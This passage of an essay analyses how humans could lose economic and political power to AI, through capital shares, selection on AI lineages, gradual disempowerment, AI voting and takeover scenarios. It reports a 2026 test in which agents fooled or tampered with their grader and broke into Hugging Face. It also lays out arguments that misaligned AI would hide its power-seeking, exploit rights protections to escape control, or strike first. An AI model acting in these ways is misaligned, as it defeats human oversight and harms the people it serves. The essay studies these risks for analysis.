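Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work at most one. But human work is limited, while machines can multiply. As *K* grows, people come to have nearly all the satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, so they will pay very little for more. With *L* fixed at 1, human work accounts for about 9 per cent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when *K* is 5, and 99 per cent when *K* is 10. In that last case, nearly everyone with a job would be performing, playing sport or doing something else that people value because a human does it.

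Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero. Human work will stay scarce, but so will natural beaches, historical artefacts and minerals. Mining alone is 1.2 per cent of American GDP, about twice the wage bill for arts, entertainment and recreation. People can also have unlimited demand for some machine-made goods. Armies want more weapons than their rivals have, and someone might spend any amount on a longer life or on creating happy artificial minds. One rich person who always wants more of such things could push capital's share toward 100 per cent.

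Time is also scarce. People who spend an evening at a human concert give up AI entertainment that might be better in every respect except that no human made it. Trammell compares this with passengers who prefer driverless taxis and wouldn't take one with a human driver even if it were free. If most customers came to feel this way about most human services, wages themselves could fall to zero. A few stars might also earn most of the wages that remained, so average pay could be high while everyone else earned very little.

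All of this assumes the customers are human. An AI with its own money might not care whether a person was playing the violin, so demand for human work would depend on how much of the world's wealth humans still had.

### Living on capital

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes most fully a world in which humans live on what they own. Emulated workers, or "ems", multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of their hardware. Employers mostly copy the most productive people, so most of the workforce are copies of a few hundred humans. The ems run much faster than human brains and live in a few very dense cities, and their economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans can't compete for jobs, but those who bought shares, land or other assets beforehand can live comfortably on the returns. Those who own nothing must rely on charity or public support.

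The argument works just as well for AI software as for emulations. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes a similar division, in which AI "laborers" create the wealth while existing owners of capital probably keep the machines. But calling these owners "humans" can be misleading. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt and 42 per cent own no shares, while the richest 1 per cent hold 54 per cent of household-owned shares.

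They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They think the coefficient might settle at around 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. In practice the rich would probably save more and earn higher returns, so the gap would keep widening. A family that spent its fortune would have no wages to rebuild it with.

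Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to people who started rich, saved most of their returns, took the right amount of risk, and bound their heirs to do the same. Most humans could lose their economic influence this way even if AIs owned nothing.

They propose a progressive tax on capital, ideally a global one. Capital already moves abroad more easily than workers do, and very fast growth would make this worse. If two countries started with equal capital and one raised its tax, investors could respond by putting all their new money in the other. That country's capital relative to the first would then double in around a decade at a 5 per cent return, but in less than a year at 100 per cent. Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers as long as labour still matters, because less equipment per worker means lower wages. Whether governments could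 impose the tax depends partly on who still controls them.

### When AI systems own the capital

Now suppose that AI systems can own property. Humans start with 99 per cent of the world's wealth, which grows by 60 per cent a year, and AI systems start with 1 per cent, which grows by 70 per cent. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth rises each year by a factor of 1.7/1.6, or 1.0625. To become equal, AI wealth has to make up a factor of 99:

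ln 99 ÷ ln 1.0625 ≈ 76 years

After another 76 years, AI systems would own 99 per cent. The starting share affects the timing much less than the gap in growth rates does. If humans began with 99.99 per cent, parity would take only twice as long. If AI wealth grew by 61 per cent a year, parity would take about 740 years.

By the time the lines crossed, human wealth would have grown about three million billion times, so humans could live in great luxury even with a falling share of total wealth. Growth on this scale may be impossible. The Sun gives off only about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses now, so even if all of it were used, the wealth produced per unit of energy would have to rise more than a hundredfold for growth to last 76 years. If growth slowed before the lines crossed, the human share could stop falling.

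The example also needs a reason for the lasting gap. Better investment skill is a weak reason, because humans could hire AI advisers. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget for advice to end up with equally good advice. Large investors also earn higher returns, which would favour humans at the start. Spending is a more plausible cause. If everyone earned 70 per cent and humans spent a seventh of their returns, human wealth would grow by 60 per cent. But after twenty years at that rate, humans would be 12,000 times richer and would find it hard to spend a seventh of their returns. They could probably save almost everything and still live in luxury. An AI would also have to pay for its chips and power.

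Some humans would still spend more than the most patient AI systems, and over a long enough period even a small difference in spending would decide who owned nearly everything. Trammell and Patel's rule that the most patient investors inherit the earth applies to AI systems as well as humans.

The most important assumption is about ownership. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the AI entrepreneurs are themselves capital, which humans own and pass on to their heirs. If the law never changed, the share owned by AI systems would stay at zero at any growth rate. A reader of the essay replied that AI systems will probably end up owning the capital anyway, and cited *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. According to the reader's summary, rapid change creates new kinds of capital that existing owners don't hold. Nobody can buy a share of everything, because outsiders know too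 little about the new businesses, while the AI systems would know more and could keep the best opportunities for themselves.

That essay accepts that humans could live as a class of rentiers, off their property, but objects to counting on this. The objection is plausible where AI systems already trade for themselves, but the essay doesn't explain how they first get legal title. Governments could grant AI systems property rights. AI managers could also gain practical control of funds that still legally belonged to humans, and then the official division of wealth would no longer show who decided how to use it.

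### Selection without intention

Natural selection could change how AI systems behave even if humans kept all the property. It requires things that make copies of themselves, differences between them that carry over to the copies, and competition for limited resources. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that AI systems meet these conditions because companies deploy copies of them, training produces variation, and different families of systems compete for chips, money and attention. Systems whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, whether or not they want to reproduce.

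Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If minds can copy and edit themselves freely, those that put everything into work and replication will outnumber those that spend time on art, friendship or play. Consciousness might also disappear if it didn't help minds compete. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to competition among AI developers, which can favour systems that protect themselves and acquire resources.

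Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that such fears wrongly treat language models as animals. An animal must maintain its own body or die, and natural selection has given it drives to survive, compete and reproduce. A language model produces text for others, its goals come from its users' prompts, and nothing in its history gave it a drive to dominate. A more general version of this objection is that people select AI for usefulness, as farmers select cows for milk, so selection should make AI more useful.

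This is a good reason not to assume that today's chatbots secretly want power. But selection can act on behaviour that no drive produces. It favours whatever gets a system copied, which may be behaviour that only looks useful to the people doing the selecting. Lo and Zhao point to a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the company Hugging Face. The test shows that agents can do serious damage without an evolved urge to dominate, though not that such behaviour spreads over generations. Humans could also lose their influence to systems that never tried to rule them and simply stopped spending resources on them.

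### When does selection favour helping humans?

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would need us in order to exist. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to find out when this would be true. The model contains no data about how AI systems have evolved.

The model's basic unit is a lineage, a family of AI copies with the same inherited policy. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment, assumed to last between three months and a year. Each copy is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned copy spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans, such as public health work, while a self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. The policy sets the share of a lineage's copies that are aligned.

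An AI lineage that helps humans has to get something its competitors don't, or helping would seem to be a losing strategy. If its help makes people richer and they build more data centres, every lineage benefits, including those that did nothing. In the model, the helpful lineage's advantage comes from how humans respond to failures that hit all the copies at once, such as a flaw in shared software or a loss of power. Such a failure happens in each generation with probability *p*. Humans then restore aligned copies with probability *s* and self-directed copies with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help.

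The aligned copies work like an insurance policy. They slow growth in normal generations, but they are the ones most likely to survive a failure. A lineage's size multiplies from one generation to the next, so one near-total loss can cancel many good years. Let *a* be the lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by the humans' ability to restore it. If humans give no other reward, the aligned share that grows fastest in the long run is:

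*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The formula then subtracts one term for help that humans mistakenly give to self-directed copies, and another for what the lineage can do for itself.

In Lo and Zhao's example, a lineage has a 2 per cent chance of failure per generation, and alignment carries a 10 per cent penalty. If humans always target correctly and the lineage cannot repair itself, selection favours a lineage that is 20 per cent aligned. Selection eliminates alignment if humans target correctly less than about 86 per cent of the time. It also does so if the lineage's ability to restore itself reaches about a fifth of humans' ability to restore it, so Butler's argument fails long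 before machines can do without us.

The result is much better if humans also reward aligned copies in normal generations. Once the extra reward exceeds what a copy loses by helping, selection favours complete alignment. With 90 per cent accurate targeting, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of a copy's normal output would be enough in this example. Paying customers could provide such a reward, which gives the argument from usefulness some support. But they would need to know what really benefits them and keep enough of the world's wealth to pay for it.

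### Too little alignment for human survival

The level of alignment that is best for an AI lineage's own growth can be too low for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow, self-directed activity makes it shrink, and both effects strengthen as AI systems become more numerous relative to humans. Humans then survive only if some minimum share of the activity is aligned. The table uses the same example, with an assumed minimum of 10 per cent.

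| | For any alignment to survive selection | For at least 10 per cent alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting accuracy, if AI cannot restore itself | above 85.5 per cent | above 91.5 per cent |
| AI's restoring ability relative to humans', with perfect targeting | below 0.20 | below 0.10 |

If humans always target correctly and the AI has 15 per cent of their restoring ability, some alignment survives, but less than humans need. The required minimum could be much higher, at least half the copies, if a self-directed copy did as much harm as an aligned copy did good and AI's influence had no upper limit. In this example, selection never supports more than a fifth of copies being aligned without extra rewards. Humans would die out if the AI population could also outgrow them without their help.

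Conditions that start out favourable may not last. A lineage of AIs can put resources into repairing itself, and once this protects it better than helping humans does, selection eliminates alignment. Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect without any new technology, because each copy gets a smaller share of a fixed amount of human help. People may also stop directing their help to the systems that help them. Checking which systems are really helpful takes effort, and if everyone benefits from the checking, people who leave it to others get the benefits without the effort.

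The outcome also depends on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that started from the same conditions and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of them, alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations, and the human population kept growing after that. In others, AI numbers grew too fast early on and the human population shrank. That left people less able to restore AI systems and gave AI less reason to help them. If AI can't restore itself at all, its population collapses as humans decline, so in the model it never drives them to extinction.

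Humans could instead punish self-directed systems by restricting how many copies they make. In an example from Lo and Zhao, where evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of copies, genuine alignment wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a copy's offspring. Self-directed systems still do better under a weaker penalty, while a stronger one favours systems that spend resources on looking aligned, because honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake. The benefits may also fade after the controls end. If humans then treated all systems alike, a fully aligned lineage that gave up 5 per cent of its resources per generation would lose more than nine-tenths of its relative size over 50 AI generations, or about one human generation.

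Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, and nobody has good estimates of most of the numbers they depend on. The model assumes harm to humans but includes no mechanism for it. The insurance argument also depends on copies in a lineage acting independently. If they all did the same thing at once, as copies of one trained system might well do, mixing would lose its advantage.

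Selection could also be slow. AI lineages took a median of 12 to 45 human generations to approach the behaviour that selection favoured in simulations that began after human controls ended but in which humans still targeted their help. At 25 years per generation, that is 300 to 1,100 years, long enough for people to notice the change and respond if they still had the means.

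## Could humans lose control of their institutions?

People who saw AI systems drifting away from human interests would have to respond through governments, courts, companies and elections, and they could lose control of those too. Institutions might gradually stop needing people, people might share power with AI persons who then outvoted them, or AI systems might seize power against everybody's wishes. (If a small group of humans seized it with AI's help, most people would be just as powerless, but someone human would still be in charge.)

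### A state that doesn't need its people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI trying to take it. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human workers, soldiers, officials and customers, so neglecting people damages the systems themselves, even where nobody can vote. They think this dependence may matter more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

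The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and this helped turn both into democracies within two generations. By contrast, the rulers of rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar revenue, can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

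Suppose a democracy gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers spend. AI then takes over most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies instead. Its revenue may well go up. But bad schools, which used to cost the treasury money in the long run, now cost it almost nothing, and the government could lose a tenth of its budget if one AI company moved its data centres abroad. Ministers could then start to put keeping AI companies ahead of improving schools, even if they were no crueller than before.

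The same government has reasons to replace its own staff. AI officials work around the clock, and a state that keeps human soldiers may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a mutiny. An obedient AI police force would not pose that risk, and AI surveillance could let the government break up a protest before it started. AI systems also draft the laws and advise the judges, and the law grows until nobody can follow it without an AI's help. Elections still take place, but a government that disregards them no longer has to fear a tax revolt, a general strike or a disobedient army.

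Voters could try to stop this early on, while they still have all of that leverage. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be hard because losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and persuading the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and favourable laws then make them richer. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem to another system. If the government replaces lost wages with payments from AI taxes, people depend on the state for income but no longer fund it, which gives it economic leverage over them. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control of the government might prevent both, but then whoever shapes public opinion also gains more control of it.

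AI could also change how opinions spread. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a creed could become. If AI systems wrote, passed on and read most of the world's text, they could keep such a creed going whatever it did to people. An early and mostly harmless case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies.

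In the milder outcome, people live well but have little say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and larger audiences than before but remain marginal within modern states. In the harsher outcome, people can no longer afford necessities. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, estimated a 50 per cent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result. The argument about taxes and soldiers doesn't support a figure like that, because each step in it is a tendency of unknown strength and extinction would take several more steps.

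### Resistance, and obedient AI

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual loss of control include only the kind of feedback that makes things worse. They describe society sliding toward disaster with no effective organised resistance, which is not how people have usually responded to new technology. People also act on what they expect. If enough depositors expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Expectations about AI could likewise start serious conflict well before AI has replaced most workers. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

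This is a good reason not to assume that a gradual loss of control is automatic. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people who resist still face competition. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may become weaker than its neighbours. They support mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a rule is, the more people gain by evading it.

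Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early years of automation, when people still do most of a country's work. A general strike can bring down a government then, but it probably can't once people do only 5 per cent of the work. Even in the early years, resistance could fail, and a government frightened by unrest might automate its police faster.

Another objection is that the AI systems in these institutions would do what people told them. Citizens could ask an AI adviser whether a new law would weaken them, and owners could have AI systems look after their investments. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the kind of problem that would be solved by corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI or shut it down. Another thinks technical success is necessary but not sufficient, because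 nobody knows what to do with it.

Relying on obedience is a problem because an AI has to obey someone in particular. A finance ministry's AI could accept every correction from the ministry and still leave taxpayers with no influence. Formal authority may not help them much. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no real say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. English kings lost their power through events that were hard to miss, though. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and James II lost his throne to an invasion.

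If the ministry's AI obeyed the minister personally, a human would still hold power, and the problem would be that so few humans did. For humans in general to lose influence gradually, either AI systems would have to serve institutions rather than anyone in them, or leaders would have to keep handing decisions to AI because their rivals did. Competition seems the more likely cause because it doesn't require AI systems to behave unusually. But the gradual account is probably weakest here, since competition would have to stay fierce for a long time and leaders would have to fail to agree on limits even though they had the most power to lose.

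### Giving AI persons the vote

People might also give up power because they think it is right. If some AI systems are persons, keeping them as property could be a great wrong. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that, within ten years of the first digital minds, only about a third of citizens would support giving them civil rights beyond protection from harm. But *Why digital minds could be a big deal* notes that the political climate could change rapidly. Possible causes include large-scale persuasion by AI systems, an incident that makes national news, and advocacy by AI companies.

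Suppose 8 billion humans and 80 billion AI persons share an electorate, and everyone votes. Humans then have 8/88 of the votes, or about 9 per cent. A proposal needs just over 44 billion votes to pass, so if 56 per cent of the AIs support it, it passes even if every human votes against it. If humans all voted the same way, they could still decide any question on which the AIs split more evenly than 55 to 45. But humans rarely all vote the same way, and their share would keep falling as the AI population grew.

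Voters who can copy themselves cause a further problem, because the number of votes depends on who can pay for hardware. Suppose that running an AI person costs 50 cents an hour, the invented figure used earlier for an AI lawyer. A party that expected to lose by just under a million votes could start a million loyal copies on election morning, run them for an hour, and shut them down again for $500,000. If the law required voters to have been running for a full year, the same votes would cost about $4.4 billion. Most parties couldn't afford that, but it would be a small amount compared with the budget of a large country, which the winner might hope to control.

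Shulman and Bostrom point out that we would probably change the rules if humans could duplicate themselves, and that similar rules for digital minds might therefore be fair. For example, anyone who makes copies could have to share a single vote with them, so that each member of a group of a thousand has a thousandth of a vote. This works for exact copies, but a party could instead train a million slightly different minds that all supported it. Somebody would then have to decide which of them counted as copies, and because there is no agreed way to count AI individuals, the election could depend on that disputed decision.

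Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They would allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies even if those copies mattered morally as much as anyone else.

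An AI majority would control transfer payments and property law, so AI voters would set the terms on which humans could live off their investments. Those voters could have decent motives and still leave humans worse off. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. An impartial voter might see this as a strong reason to spend less on humans.

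Shulman and Bostrom also think that if digital minds made the world astronomically rich, humans could do extremely well on 0.01 per cent of its resources, and the other 99.99 per cent would be almost as good for the digital minds as having everything. The hard part is getting the digital majority to keep this bargain once humans can no longer enforce it.

Legal personhood is separate from the right to vote. Corporations are legal persons that can own property and sue, and in the United States they can also fund political activity, but they can't vote. AI systems with the same status could gain a lot of influence without voting.

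The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying. Such laws make it less likely that a state court will accidentally grant rights to AI. But they have no force in other countries, and a later legislature can repeal them with an ordinary majority.

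### Takeover by misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how experts think humanity could lose control of superintelligence. The scenarios range from a single system suddenly taking over after seeming cooperative to people ceding control little by little, as in the gradual account.

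The argument that AI could stage a hostile takeover starts from the fact that developers can't reliably give a system exactly the goals they want, or check which goals it has. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a system with goals its developers didn't intend could have reason to seek power and hide that it was doing so. If it were far more capable than humans, they might be unable to stop it or regain control.

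Amadori and colleagues find experts who reject different parts of this. Some expect that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it, and worry about what that person or country will do next. Others expect AI to take over many jobs without becoming powerful enough to overturn the existing order.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence for the first part of the argument. It shows that capable agents, even hundreds of them together, can go well beyond what anyone authorised while working on a test. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek lasting power, because the agents directed much of their effort at the system that graded them. It also didn't test whether AI systems could keep what they had taken against a determined human response, which a takeover would require. People discovered the break-in, but that is only limited comfort, since an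 AI system that hid its actions successfully wouldn't appear in any record of incidents.

### Noticing in time

The three possibilities differ in how much has to go wrong, and in how long people would have to correct it.

| | What has to be true | Early signs | When it becomes hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss | AI replaces most workers, officials and soldiers, and competition defeats attempts to limit this | Workers' share of income falls, AI makes more corporate decisions, laws become harder to understand | When people can no longer put pressure on governments by withholding work, taxes or obedience |
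| Handover by consent | People accept many AI systems as persons, and limits on copying or voting fail | Campaigns, bills and court rulings | When AI voters can block a repeal |
| Hostile takeover | AI systems have unintended goals and can defeat humans and any AI systems that help them | Unauthorised behaviour, or possibly nothing | Almost immediately, if it succeeds |

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the gradual account, argues that much of the work on gradual loss of control can wait, because people will understand the problem better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help them. The danger of a takeover, by contrast, may become apparent only when it is too late to respond. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly expects much of the effort against gradual loss to come after AI is in wide use, in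 managing how society adopts it and making sure that people's needs are met.

This argument is convincing about when people would notice a gradual loss of control, but less convincing about whether they could reverse it. Many of the signs would be ambiguous. A fall in workers' share of income, for example, could equally mean that people were getting richer from their investments. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they list the point at which such changes become dangerous as an open research question. Meeting people's needs after AI has taken their jobs also requires a government that still has some reason to care about them. The best time to act is therefore while people still do much of the work, although the case for acting will look weakest then.

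A handover by consent would be the easiest to notice, because it would require a public change in the law or a public ruling. Humans could still have little time to reconsider. If there were 80 million AI voters at first and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber 8 billion humans in less than seven years. If the AI voters really were persons, taking away their votes would be a serious wrong, even while humans still had the power to do so.

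These routes could also lead to one another. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* warns that AI systems could exploit badly designed protections for digital minds to gain power or escape human control, so a misaligned system might ask for its freedom rather than try to take it by force. If a hostile system took control of a government's army, police and civil service after they had been automated, there would be no human soldiers or officials to refuse its orders.

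## Could humans keep a secure place among far more AI minds?

Other Americans outnumber Alaskans by more than 400 to one and could easily beat them in a civil war. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other forty-nine states could amend the constitution and take it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that the main reason they don't is that nobody else would feel their own property was safe afterwards.

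Being outnumbered therefore doesn't by itself make a group powerless. If each of 8 billion people had a thousand AI systems working faithfully for them, there would be 8 trillion AI minds, and people would have more power over the world than ever. AI systems with their own aims would often be rivals, and they might want courts and property law to protect them from each other. They could also be so productive that keeping every human rich would take very little of their output.

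Humans would lose their place only if all of these protections failed. A single event could defeat several of them at once, which makes this more likely than if each could only fail independently. For example, an AI system that suddenly became far more capable than everyone else would not need courts or trading partners.

### AI systems that act for people

The most direct safeguard is AI that reliably serves the humans it acts for. The danger, as with the finance ministry's AI, is that it obeys too few people. One argument in the discussion of *On owning galaxies*, an online essay about who would own the universe after superintelligence, is that the head of an AI company could have its systems obey him personally. He would have to buy off some other powerful people, but far fewer than all the world's property owners. This is speculation about motives, but obedient AI protects the public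 only if many people already share control of it.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people could make sure a large majority of the digital minds they create have good lives and want to uphold human rights, including when those minds design their successors. This safeguard would work even if AI persons were not anyone's servants. Humans could be outvoted every time and still be safe, as long as those values lasted.

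Many people would object to genetically engineering children to support the existing order. Shulman and Bostrom think the case of digital minds may be different. A programmer has to give an AI some preferences, whereas parents can leave their child's genes alone. It might also be possible to build a digital mind without hidden desires that conflict with the ones its makers chose. These are fair points, but a feudal lord who could manufacture contented serfs could use the same arguments. Designing digital minds to respect human rights is easier to defend than designing them to serve.

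### Property that AIs also rely on

Assadi's safeguard doesn't depend on AIs caring about humans. If AIs own property under the same laws as people, an AI that helps to rob humans risks being robbed next. Even if it isn't, other AIs may stop working and investing, which would leave less to buy. He points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. Assadi thinks these incentives would protect even humans who did no work and lived entirely on their capital. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says he originally called AI property rights the best way to reduce the risk of a violent AI revolt, but removed that claim because he hadn't argued for it.

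The argument fails if AIs can agree on a different rule that leaves humans out. Assadi considers three such rules:

- **One AI owns everything.** This would take a sudden jump in ability. Assadi puts the chance of an explosion of AI progress driven by software alone at 5 to 10 per cent, which is a personal estimate.
- **Only beings that are extremely good at coordinating own property.** Assadi replies that Amazon is vastly better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet the man is safe from Amazon. The clearest exception he knows is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where a far more advanced society arrived suddenly and shared no legal system with the people it destroyed.
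- **Only AIs own property.** Assadi sees no special reason for AIs to divide the world this way, unless humans encourage it by denying rights to all of them.

His answer to the third is the weakest. For centuries English law gave a married woman's money and goods to her husband, and this didn't make men fear for their own property, because everyone could see the line between men and married women. The line between humans and AIs might be just as clear, so AIs could take human property without fearing for their own. Brain emulations and companies that mix humans and AIs would blur the line, and both would probably be more common if AI developed gradually.

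AIs may also be able to take human wealth without stealing it. *On owning galaxies* argues that a vastly smarter AI could get people to sign away everything they own in a legally binding way. The law could put human wealth in trusts that nobody can sell, as families sometimes do for reckless heirs. But someone would have to manage the trusts, and by then the best managers would probably be AIs.

### Could rights for AI make peace more attractive?

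Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that AI rights would protect humans from violence. They consider AI systems that are misaligned, able to plan, and strong enough to threaten humanity but not certain to win. Under present law, the owner of such a system can delete or retrain it, so it has reason to strike first, and humans have reason to strike before it does. The model gives these payoffs:

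| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays better. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

A legal right not to be deleted may not be enough to prevent war between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein model this right as a transfer from humans to an AI that submits and still has to work for them. The AI must receive at least 1,000 to prefer submission to war, and humans must keep at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met only if humans have at least 4,000 to divide. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep the promise, because every improvement in the AIs' treatment would leave humans with less.

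Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time and sue the buyer if it didn't provide that time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than either could get from a successful surprise attack.

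The model ignores discounting, although people and AIs may value later gains less. According to the paper, including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. With these payoffs, that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000. At one trade a day, this is a discount of about 20 per cent a year. An AI that saw a one-in-five chance each year that humans would cancel its rights could still prefer a surprise attack. More frequent or more valuable trades would solve the problem, and the numbers are only illustrative. But peace still depends on both sides expecting the arrangement to last. Mutual attack also remains stable in the model, because each side should attack if it expects the other to. Publicly granting rights could help by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

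In the discussion of a post about *AI rights for human safety*, a reader raises the more serious objection that humans may have nothing worth buying once AI undercuts them at every task. Salib and Goldstein accept that their case for peace fails if this happens, but they think whether it happens depends on what AIs are short of. If AIs lack chips, they can hire people to maintain servers and pay them in food and energy, which the AIs can easily spare. If they lack energy, human workers use up what the AIs need most, and the AIs would do better to seize the power supply. An energy shortage is a real possibility, given how fast AI's electricity use is growing. Assadi's argument avoids this objection because it relies on AIs' fear of each other rather than on demand for human labour.

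AIs could also use their rights to become rich and strong enough to win a war against humans easily. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model, conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. Their reply depends on the model's assumption that attacking is the best strategy without rights. If AIs and humans would probably have avoided war without them, giving AIs a way to build up resources could increase the danger. Salib and Goldstein would reduce this danger by denying AIs the rights to copy themselves, improve themselves and keep their activities private. They would also ban AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and they suggest that humans might prepare a way to cripple chip production if attacked. All of this requires humans to detect violations by systems that may be cleverer than they are.

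Even complete success would bring peace but might not preserve human influence. Foreign companies can own property and sue in American courts but cannot vote, and humans could end up in much the same position in an AI economy.

### How much is 0.01 per cent?

A fixed share of resources would protect humans who had nothing to sell. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for a case where digital minds get much more welfare from each unit of resources than humans do. The zeros in the table are a simplification, and the other figures follow their estimates.

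| Policy | Value if only total welfare matters | Value from an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | close to 0 | 100 |
| Everything to digital minds | 100 | close to 0 |
| 99.99 per cent to digital minds, 0.01 per cent to humans | 99.99 | 90 or more |

If each side has an even chance of getting its way, each can expect a result worth 50 on average by its own standard. The third policy gives those who want to maximise total welfare 99.99 and supporters of humanity at least 90. Supporters of humanity should therefore refuse it only if they are more than 90 per cent sure of winning, and the other side only if it is more than 99.99 per cent sure. Someone unsure which moral view is right has a further reason to accept, because the third policy does well on both.

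The human share can be this valuable because the economy could be so large. If it grew a million-fold, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times today's world economy. Divided among 8 billion people, that would be about $1.4 million a year each, compared with about $14,000 now.

But 0.01 per cent of today's economy would give each human only $1.40 a year. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that share equalled the whole of today's economy, which would take about 310 years at 3 per cent annual growth or 35 years at 30 per cent. Any such agreement would need to guarantee people a minimum income until then.

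It would also need to treat land separately, because one ten-thousandth of Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, or less than two square metres per person. A better bargain might leave most of Earth to humans and most of the solar system to AIs. This would be a small concession for a civilisation spanning the solar system, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

People who lived this well could still have little power. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls this outcome "peaceful human disempowerment" if it comes about without violence. An income of $1.4 million a year would buy a very good life, but for every dollar that humans together had, the AIs would have $9,999 that they could spend on changing the rules. Shulman and Bostrom liken protected humans to other groups that society supports at some expense, including white rhinos and the British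 royal family. Rhinos can live well on a reserve without having any say in whether it stays open. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of a good human life would rate the third policy well below 90.

A digital majority that cared only about total welfare would also have an enormous moral reason to break the bargain. The human share could support another 10³⁴ minds, on Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster.

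### Fewer copies, or no AI persons

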